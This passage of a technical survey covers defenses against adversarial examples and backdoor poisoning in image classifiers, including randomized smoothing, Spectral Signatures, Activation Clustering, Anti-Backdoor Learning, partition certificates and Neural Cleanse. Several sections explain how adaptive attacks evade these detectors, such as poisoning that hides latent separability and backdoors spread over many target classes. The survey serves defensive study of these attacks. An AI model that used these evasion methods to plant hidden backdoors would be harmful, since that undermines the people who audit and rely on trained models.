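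Five of the seven defenses transformed the input before classifying it. The table gives the results for four of them. These four used different datasets and limits, so the rows are not comparable.

| Input transformation | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuild the image from patches of clean images, or drop and restore pixels | Over 60% | 0% |
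| Resize and pad the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replace the image with a nearby one that a generative model rates as more likely | 46% | 9% |

The fifth defense, Defense-GAN, partly succeeded. It replaces the input with a similar image from a generative network, and the new attack worked on 45% of the handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues attribute this partial success to errors in how Defense-GAN reproduces images, not to the idea behind it. They found adversarial examples among the images the generator could produce, and a perfect version of the defense would have passed these through unchanged.

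The first defense in the table, when combined with adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack cut this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. An attack with no limit on how much it changes an image should always succeed, since it could turn every image plain gray, so a defense that withstands one is probably masking its gradients.

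A defense can pass these checks and still mask its gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes two defenses that generally pass them but may still mask their gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), the masking came from an ordinary differentiable network placed in front of a classifier, with no rounding or other obvious obstacle to gradients. AutoAttack's gradient attacks largely failed against it. Query attacks could get around the masking, but not when the defender chose at random among several such models. AutoAttack's version for randomized models contains only gradient attacks. RobustBench restricts the kinds of models it accepts, partly to keep such defenses out. Its figures are still upper limits on the true robust accuracy, and in later studies, adaptive attacks have reduced the robust accuracy of some models with good AutoAttack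 scores to nearly zero.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

A defender could also try to detect adversarial inputs and reject them, but this approach has a poor record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. An attacker who knows the detector can search for a change to the input that both fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low.

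One of the seven masked defenses was a detector of this kind, based on the distances between an input and its neighbors. It missed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know the detector existed. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) defeated newer detectors. Triggered inputs are easier to filter in one respect, because a backdoor attacker usually has to choose the trigger during training and can't redesign it for each input.

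### Randomized smoothing

All the robust accuracies so far measure how often the tested attacks failed, so a better attack could lower them. A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for the standard form of randomized smoothing. At the time, randomized smoothing was the only certified defense known to work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

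The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to it many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. In practice, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train f on noisy images, so that it can classify them at all.
2. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class, A.
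3. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f answers A. Cohen and colleagues chose a bound that fails at most 0.1% of the time.
5. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. The class probabilities sum to one, so the runner-up has at most 1 − p. Substituting q = 1 − p and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) gives the formula in step 5.

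To see why R is safe, suppose an attacker changes the image by δ. The noisy copies all shift by δ too, and A may lose votes. How many it loses depends on f, and the defender knows only that A had at least a share p before the shift. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst f consistent with this has a flat boundary between A and the other class, at right angles to δ. For that f, the share of votes for A after the shift is

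Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is R.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is R ≈ 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A change of length 1.0 leaves A with at least Φ(2.33 − 2) ≈ 63% of the votes, so the prediction does not change. A change of length 1.5 could leave A with as little as 25%. A change of ℓ2 length 1.0 can turn a single value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by about 8 brightness steps each.

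On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, the smoothed classifiers correctly classified 49% with a certified radius of at least 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. As the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies.

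These results are hard to compare with the RobustBench scores. If an attacker changes every value of a 224 × 224 color image by 4/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest of those radii. Gaussian smoothing certifies only an ℓ2 ball, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes and results on the limits of smoothing. Other researchers bound how fast a network's output can change with its input, which gives a certificate without random noise. *LipShiFT* (2025) does this for a vision transformer, but its tests use small images and a limit of 36/255, or about 0.14.

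### Why the certificate does not cover triggers

A trigger that turns a 3 × 3 patch of a color image from black to white changes 27 values (nine pixels in three color channels) from 0 to 1, so the ℓ2 length of the change is √27 ≈ 5.2. The patch covers less than 0.02% of a 224 × 224 image, but the change is far larger than the radius of 1.16 in the example. Each value also changes by 255 brightness steps, while adversarial training usually covers changes of at most 4 or 8 steps.

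The defender can't fix this just by collecting more votes. Even if f gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, p only reaches about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. To certify a change of 5.2, σ would have to be almost 1.4, and accuracy on ImageNet had already dropped to 44% at σ = 1.0. A cleverer proof would not help either, because Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer, and a backdoored network could be that classifier.

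A smoothed classifier's certificate can cover a backdoor trigger if the trigger is small enough. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used on grayscale digits changes an image by a distance of at most 1.0. If the smoothed classifier certifies a clean digit with a radius of 1.16, adding that pixel can't change the classifier's answer. This holds even if the network has a backdoor, because the proof assumes nothing about the underlying network f.

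For the same reason, a certificate is not evidence that the network is clean. It guarantees that the answer stays the same near the input the defender received, not that the answer is right. If that input contains a trigger, the defender never sees the clean original. The noise also may not hide the trigger. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts the image by about 0.5 in the direction of the patch, while the patch itself shifts it by 5.2, so a network can still recognize the patch in almost every noisy copy. If the training data contain poisoned examples, step 1 of the procedure adds noise to those too, which teaches the network to respond to the trigger through noise. The smoothed classifier could then return the attacker's target class with a large, valid radius.

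## Defenses that clean the training data or change the training

A developer who trains a model on outside data has access to any poisoned examples in it, so they can try to find and delete them or train in a way that limits the damage.

Most data filters rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's latent representation. Suppose some training images labeled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a sticker. The network recognizes the real speed-limit signs by their usual features and the mislabeled stop signs by the sticker. If its activations reflect this difference, the images with that label form two clusters, and the defender can delete the poisoned one. To get these activations, the defender first has to train a network on the poisoned data, which lets it learn the backdoor.

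### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for the direction in which its representations vary most. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, compute the latent representation R(x) of every example with that label, and subtract their mean R̂ from each one.
3. Stack these centered vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, as a vector of length 1, along which the rows spread out most.
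4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², its squared projection on v.
5. Remove the 1.5m examples with the highest scores from each class, where m is an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The method works if v points from the clean examples toward the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let Δ be the difference between the mean representations of its clean and poisoned examples. The covariance matrix of the class, which gives the variance in every direction, is then

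Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along Δ. Suppose 5% of the class is poisoned, the two means are 10 units apart, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance along Δ is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75, compared with 1 in perpendicular directions, so v lies along Δ. The overall mean is 0.5 units from the clean mean and 9.5 from the poisoned one. Clean examples therefore score about 1.25 on average, and poisoned examples about 91.

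Tran and colleagues proved more generally that if neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, some cutoff along v puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. The condition is harder to meet when poison is rare, since the means must be about 11σ apart at a 5% share and about 24σ apart at 1%. However, Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that works.

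They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small trigger (a single pixel, an X or an L). The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data misclassifies as the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | ASR before filtering | Poisoned images missed | ASR after retraining | Clean network |
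|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter missed the most images where the backdoor was weakest, presumably because the network had not learned to respond strongly to the trigger. In these runs, the missed images were too few to recreate the backdoor.

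Tran and colleagues also tested the filter on a class with a lot of natural variety, which could in principle hide the poison because v might point along an ordinary difference between clean images. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added triggered cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

The method discards many good images because the defender doesn't know the target class and has to filter all ten classes. With m = 250, the defender removes 3,750 images to get rid of at most 250 poisoned ones. The defender also has to guess m.

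### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train a network on the suspect data and examine one label at a time. They use independent component analysis to compress the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per example. They then use k-means to divide the examples into two clusters, each centered on its own average.

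K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding:

- **Relative size.** A clean class should split roughly in half, while a poisoned class should have one small cluster.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15.
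- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. If the network mostly returns the labels the examples already have, the cluster is probably clean. If it mostly returns some other class, the examples probably came from that class.

Only reclassification gave the right answer for all ten classes compared in clean and poisoned versions. When 30% of a class of warning signs was poisoned, its clusters held 29% and 71% of the images, but two clean classes of digits split almost the same way, 30/70. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 with or without the poison. Reclassification assigned 99% of the poisoned cluster to its source class and 100% of the clean cluster to its own label, but it requires another training run for the clusters under suspicion.

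With 10% of each class poisoned, Activation Clustering distinguished poisoned from clean MNIST digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead of the network's activations reached only 58.6%, so the learned representation was essential. The method made no mistakes on road signs with a Post-it trigger, or on film reviews with the signature "travelerthehorse" as the trigger. Chen and colleagues also repaired a digit classifier by giving the poisoned examples their correct labels and continuing to train on them for 14 passes, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

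In all of these experiments, at least 10% of the target class was poisoned, twice the smallest share that Tran and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues could not plant the road-sign backdoor with less than 10%. They also argued that the method would be hard to evade, because an attacker who controls only the data would have to make poisoned examples look like the target class to a network whose design and training settings the attacker can't choose. They saw no obvious way to do this, but called for further work.

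### When poisoned examples do not separate

A counterexample soon appeared in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which introduced a clean-label attack whose poisoned images don't visibly contain the trigger. In a test of Spectral Signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the researchers specified which class to examine and let the filter flag up to 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of source and target class, and almost half of them in the best case. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports poor separation of poisoned and clean images when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues had removed backdoors with single-pixel triggers from that dataset, so the result seems to depend on the details of the attack and the filter.

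In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately defeated latent separability, which these attackers had not necessarily set out to do. Earlier researchers had hidden the separation by controlling the whole training process, and Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the data could also hide it. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the network learns a response to the trigger strong enough to override everything else in the image. This also pushes the poisoned examples away from the clean ones, and the filters depend on that separation. Qi and colleagues built two adaptive attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, in which the backdoor works without such a dominant response.

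They tested four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images labeled as the target class. Two of the filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, are newer methods that also assume latent separability. The table shows the percentage of the poisoned images each filter removed and the ASR of a network trained on the rest. Without a filter, the ASR was 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch.

| Filter | Removed, six earlier attacks | Removed, Adaptive-Blend | Removed, Adaptive-Patch | ASR after filtering, Adaptive-Blend | ASR after filtering, Adaptive-Patch |
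|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8–98.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100 | 0 | 0 | 76.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 0–99.1 and 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100 | 6.9 | 0 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE's results changed the most. It had removed nearly all the poisoned images from every earlier attack while discarding 0.2% of the clean images, but it removed almost none of the poisoned images from the adaptive attacks.

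The older filters had trouble even with attacks not designed to evade them. Activation Clustering removed no poisoned images in two of the six earlier attacks. In an attack whose trigger works on only one source class, Spectral Signatures removed 62.9% of the poisoned images, but the ASR only fell from 96.5% to 96.4% because the remaining 56 or so were enough to plant the backdoor. A filter can therefore detect most of the poisoned images and still fail to stop the attack.

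Adaptive-Blend succeeds less often than the ordinary attack it builds on, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.0%. Both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. Even with 150, a boundary drawn by someone who knew which images were poisoned could show a difference between the clean and poisoned representations, but a defender doesn't have that information.

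Khaddaj and colleagues cite this work as an example of an attacker knowing a defense's assumption and violating it. Their own detector replaces latent separability with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) keeps the older approach and tries to improve it, applying Spectral Signatures to models that process program code. Every attack configuration tested had an ASR of 100%, even at a 1% poison rate. Better settings may help against such attacks, but they can't restore latent separability once an adaptive attacker has removed it.

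### Anti-Backdoor Learning

A defender who controls the training can monitor how the network learns as well as inspect the finished network. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned examples. The loss always fell faster on the poisoned examples, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the many features that distinguish cats from dogs.

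Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not work well. Some poisoned examples have a high loss early on, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap on purpose. During the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the loss L of each example with

sign(L − γ) · L, with γ = 0.5

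When an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. When the loss is below 0.5, its sign is flipped, so training raises it. The loss on clean examples therefore stays around 0.5, where the network gives the labeled class a probability of about 61%. The loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that many still end up below the threshold. After epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

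At a 10% poison rate, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, and the isolated 1% is only 500. At least 4,500 are still in the main training set. For the remaining 80 epochs, the network minimizes

(average L on the other examples) − (average L on the isolated examples)

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated examples, so it stops associating the trigger with the target class. The other poisoned examples usually share that trigger and target class, so unlearning the few isolated ones can cancel the effect of the rest. The defender doesn't need clean examples or have to know the poison rate.

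Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. The method was weakest against attacks called Blend, Dynamic and CBA, which kept ASRs of 16%, 18% and 30%. Blend mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, and Li and colleagues suspect that the result resembles patterns in clean photographs. They also increased the poison rate while still isolating only 1% of the data:

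| Attack | ASR at 10% poison | ASR at 50% poison | ASR at 70% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

The failures at 70% matter little in practice, since nobody should train on a dataset that is mostly poisoned. A false alarm also does little harm. When the method unlearned 1% of a clean dataset, accuracy fell only from 89.12% to 88.41%.

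On CIFAR-10, the defended models' average clean accuracy under attack was 84.76%, about four points below that of models trained on clean data, so Li and colleagues are generous in describing the two as performing alike. Some of the reduction in attack success rate may also come from data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and masking of the images). They used augmentation with the defenses but not when training the undefended networks, because it weakens backdoors.

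It is less clear whether an attacker could avoid the fast drop in loss. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, or the attacker would need many more poisoned examples. Two attacks in their tests slowed the drop somewhat, but Anti-Backdoor Learning still reduced their ASRs to below 0.1%. The adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues came later, however, and a network that learns a less dominant response to the trigger might also learn it more slowly. Good results against the ten older attacks therefore don't show whether the defense would work against these newer ones.

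### Certificates by partition

Certified defenses also exist for poisoning, where the natural limit on the attack is the number of training examples that the attacker adds or removes. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first certificate of this kind for general poisoning attacks. Their method is simple:

1. Sort the training examples into k separate groups. The group depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up all the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the group number.
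2. Train one network on each group, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same group always produces the same network.
3. To classify an input, let each network vote, and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it changes one network and at most one vote. This would not be true if the defender assigned examples to the groups in rotation, because one extra example at the front would move all the others to different groups.

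A single change does the most damage when it moves a vote from the winning class A to the runner-up B, which reduces A's lead by two. If A has n_A votes and B has n_B, the prediction is safe against

ρ = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋

changes, where t is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. (With several rival classes, the defender uses the one that gives the smallest ρ.)

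Suppose 50 networks classify an image, with 31 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and the other five spread over other classes. The lead is 17, so ρ = 8 whichever class wins ties. After eight changes, the worst result is 23 to 22, and "cat" still wins. After nine, "dog" could win 23 to 22. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, each altered example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the certificate covers only four altered examples.

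A 1% poison rate in a training set of 50,000 means 500 poisoned images, more than 60 times what this certificate covers. More networks would allow larger certificates, but even a unanimous vote of k networks can't tolerate more than k/2 changes. To cover 500 insertions, the defender would need at least 1,000 networks, each trained on about 50 images. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show the effect of using more networks, each trained on fewer images. The last column gives the number of changes that the method can certify for at least half of the test images.

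| Networks | Images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None, since the vote is wrong on over half |

Easier tasks allow much larger certificates. On MNIST, 3,000 networks trained on 20 digits each reached an accuracy of 93.36% and certified half of the test images against 509 changes to the training set, which is still only 0.85% of its size.

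The certificate also applies to backdoors. The theorem holds for any fixed input, including one with a trigger, and it applies whether the defender starts with the clean dataset or the poisoned one. Suppose the defender's data may already be poisoned and the networks vote 31 to 14 on an input. Networks trained on the original data would have given the same answer if the two datasets differ by at most eight examples. That answer can still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. A natural backdoor would violate that assumption.

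### Larger certificates and their limits

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains better certificates by using each example to train several networks. Finite Aggregation splits the data into kd small groups and gives each group to d of the kd networks, so each network still sees 1/k of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. One poisoned example can now affect d networks, but these make up the same share of the vote as before. Some of them may not have voted for the winning class, and the attacker gains less by changing their votes. The certificate counts how the affected networks actually voted, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation has to assume that every changed vote came from the winning class.

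The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 by the percentage of test images that each one classifies correctly and certifies against the given number of changes.

| Method | Networks | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation, k = 50 | 50 | 58.07 | 46.44 | 19.36 |
| Finite Aggregation, k = 50, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31 | 50.31 | 19.93 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, k = 250 | 250 | not given | 44.31 | 34.01 |
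| Finite Aggregation, k = 250, d = 16 | 4,000 | not given | 46.52 | 37.56 |

These were the best certificates for general poisoning when Wang and colleagues published them. The gain here is at most four points, and it requires 16 or 32 times as many networks. Levine and Feizi needed about a minute and a half to train each network at k = 50, so training 50 networks would take a little over an hour on one graphics processor, and training 1,600 would take about 40 hours.

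These figures are somewhat pessimistic about an attack on many inputs at once, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of changes for each test image, while a backdoor attacker has to use one poisoned dataset for every input. For a single change, Wang and colleagues also calculated the guaranteed accuracy when the attacker must use the same change for the whole test set. With 50 networks, this raised it only slightly, from 67.85% to 68.79%.

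A better way of combining the votes may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict accurately, no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, both partition methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible result when they use the learner that needs the fewest examples. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from networks that can learn from fewer examples.

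Levine and Feizi show how much this can help in an easier setting, where the attacker can change labels but not images. Every network can learn general visual features from all 50,000 images while using only its own 50 labels. This raises a single network's accuracy from 23.20% to 75.83%, and 1,000 networks together certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels. But the certificate does not cover ordinary backdoor poisoning, where the attacker also adds a trigger to the images.

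## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Someone who receives a finished model has no training set to filter or partition, but they can still search for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger, which is called trigger inversion. If one small sticker makes a network read almost every road sign as a speed limit, the user has good reason to suspect a backdoor and a rough picture of its trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this search into a test that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target class in advance.

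### One search per class

Making a clean network classify images of every other class as "cat" usually takes a large change to the images. If "cat" is the target class of a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore measures the smallest patch that makes the network assign other images to each class, and checks whether the patch for one class is far smaller than the rest.

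It treats each class t in turn as the possible target. Using the patch formula from before, with mask m and pattern δ, it solves

min over m, δ of Σₓ L(F((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; Θ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over clean images x, and the network's parameters Θ stay fixed. The first term is small when the network assigns the patched images to class t. The second is λ times the mask's L1 norm, which is the sum of its values, so a solid 4 × 4 square has a norm of 16. Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the search can follow a gradient instead of trying every set of pixels.

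With a large λ, the search would return a tiny mask that works on few images. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images. This makes the masks comparable, since each shows how much of the image a patch must cover to reach roughly the same success rate.

### The outlier test

Suppose the search on a ten-class network returns these mask norms:

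98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104, 20

The median is 100. The distances from it are 2, 2, 5, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 80, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 5.19, which would estimate the standard deviation if the norms were normally distributed. The last class's norm is 80 below the median, so its anomaly index is 80 / 5.19 ≈ 15.4. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask norm below the median, so the last class is the suspected target.

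The median matters here because the outlier hardly affects it. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the small mask would lower the mean to 93.1 and raise the standard deviation to 24.7, so the last class would score only about 3.

### Results on six backdoored networks

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They trained four of the backdoored networks using the BadNets method, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier study of the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks and below 2 for all the clean ones.

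The table compares the planted triggers with the reconstructed ones. To get the last column, the researchers took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that each trigger affected most, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set.

| Network | Classes | Mask norm, planted | Mask norm, reconstructed | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
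| German road signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks, the search found a pattern in the right place that looked roughly like the white square. It left out pixels that weren't needed to trigger the backdoor, because the mask penalty favors smaller patterns. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it found a much smaller pattern somewhere else, which still triggered the backdoor. The reconstruction can therefore expose a backdoor without showing the attacker's actual trigger. This matters to a defender who wants to recognize the trigger in live inputs.

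### Large triggers and whole-image triggers

The outlier test only works if the trigger is small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on their 32 × 32 road signs, the target class was no longer an outlier once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on the digits and 39% on the YouTube faces. Networks with more classes tend to need larger patches for their clean classes, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

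A small patch may fail entirely to reproduce a whole-image trigger, such as a color filter. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) addressed this with FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They had observed that a trigger fixes some directions of the latent representation, whatever the rest of the image shows. FeatureRE therefore searches for a transformation of the image under the added constraint that it has this effect.

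A more general method came a year later from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*. They start from the idea that every trigger replaces some elements of the input, though not necessarily pixels. If φ converts an image into another representation, such as its frequencies, the triggered image is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ δ)

When φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. UNICORN searches for φ, m and δ together, while requiring the trigger's effect to be concentrated in part of the network's activations. Reese and colleagues report that the reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60% across eight attacks. That figure covers only backdoored models. Such a flexible search might also find working transformations in clean models, so the false positive rate matters just as much.

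*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reran Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models detected, then the share of clean models flagged.

| Dataset | Classes | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% / 0% | 75% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 52.8% / 18.2% | 26.7% / 13.6% |
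| German road signs | 43 | 54.2% / 12.8% | 37.1% / 14.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 69.6% / 15.9% | 69.3% / 15.9% |

The backdoored MNIST models all had BadNets patches, which suit Neural Cleanse. On the other datasets, the attacks included blends, warps and triggers that vary between images, and Neural Cleanse missed many of them. FeatureRE did no better, although its designers built it for such triggers and reported a detection accuracy of 93%. Yu and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but they retuned Neural Cleanse's threshold for each dataset and architecture, which should have helped it. To save time on the two larger datasets, they also searched only the suspected target class.

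Neither method works well against sample-specific triggers, which have no single pattern to recover. Abbasi and colleagues likewise conclude that reconstruction works against reusable patches but works poorly against triggers that depend on the input.

### Compact triggers

The L1 norm measures how much of the image a mask covers but ignores its shape. Sixteen scattered pixels have the same norm as a solid 4 × 4 square, though the square is much more likely to be a sticker. TopoTrigger, which a team from the research institute SRI developed for the TrojAI program, therefore adds a topological prior, which penalizes masks made of many separate pieces. It also runs the search several times, with another penalty that makes each new candidate differ from the earlier ones. This helps when the first pattern found is an accidental weakness rather than the planted trigger.

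TopoTrigger replaces the outlier test with a second network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, that classifies each new model by the shape, color and success rate of its candidate triggers. Reese and colleagues report that SRI's trigger-inversion detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 in Round 4, which used image classifiers. They also found that accuracy increased by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Most buyers don't have hundreds of labeled models resembling the one they want to check, so this performance may be hard to reproduce outside the program.

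### Several target classes

An attacker can defeat the outlier test by planting backdoors for many classes. If all ten classes of a digit network had their own 4 × 4 trigger, their masks would all have norms near 16 and none would look unusual. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the test detected backdoors only when they targeted at most 3 of the 10 digits, 8 of the 43 road signs, 24 of the 65 PubFig faces or 375 of the 1,283 YouTube faces. The search still recovered the triggers when more classes were infected. In the road-sign network, every infected class had a smaller mask than every clean one, so someone looking at the reconstructed patterns could have noticed the problem.

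A single run can miss triggers when several lead to the same class. When the researchers planted nine square triggers in different positions, all leading to one road-sign class, one run found only one. They had to find and remove triggers three times before all nine had success rates below 5%.

The ABS scanner raises the activation of individual neurons and looks for those that push the output toward one class regardless of the input. It then searches for an input pattern that activates the suspicious neurons, and judges the model by how well that pattern works. Because ABS doesn't compare classes, a backdoor in one class can't hide a backdoor in another. Reese and colleagues note that neuron-based methods can locate the mechanism of an attack more precisely but require a lot of computation in networks with many neurons.

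### One source class

Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on images of every class. If a trigger turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, a patch that does the same to all the other road signs as well will need to be much larger than the trigger, and the speed-limit class may look normal.

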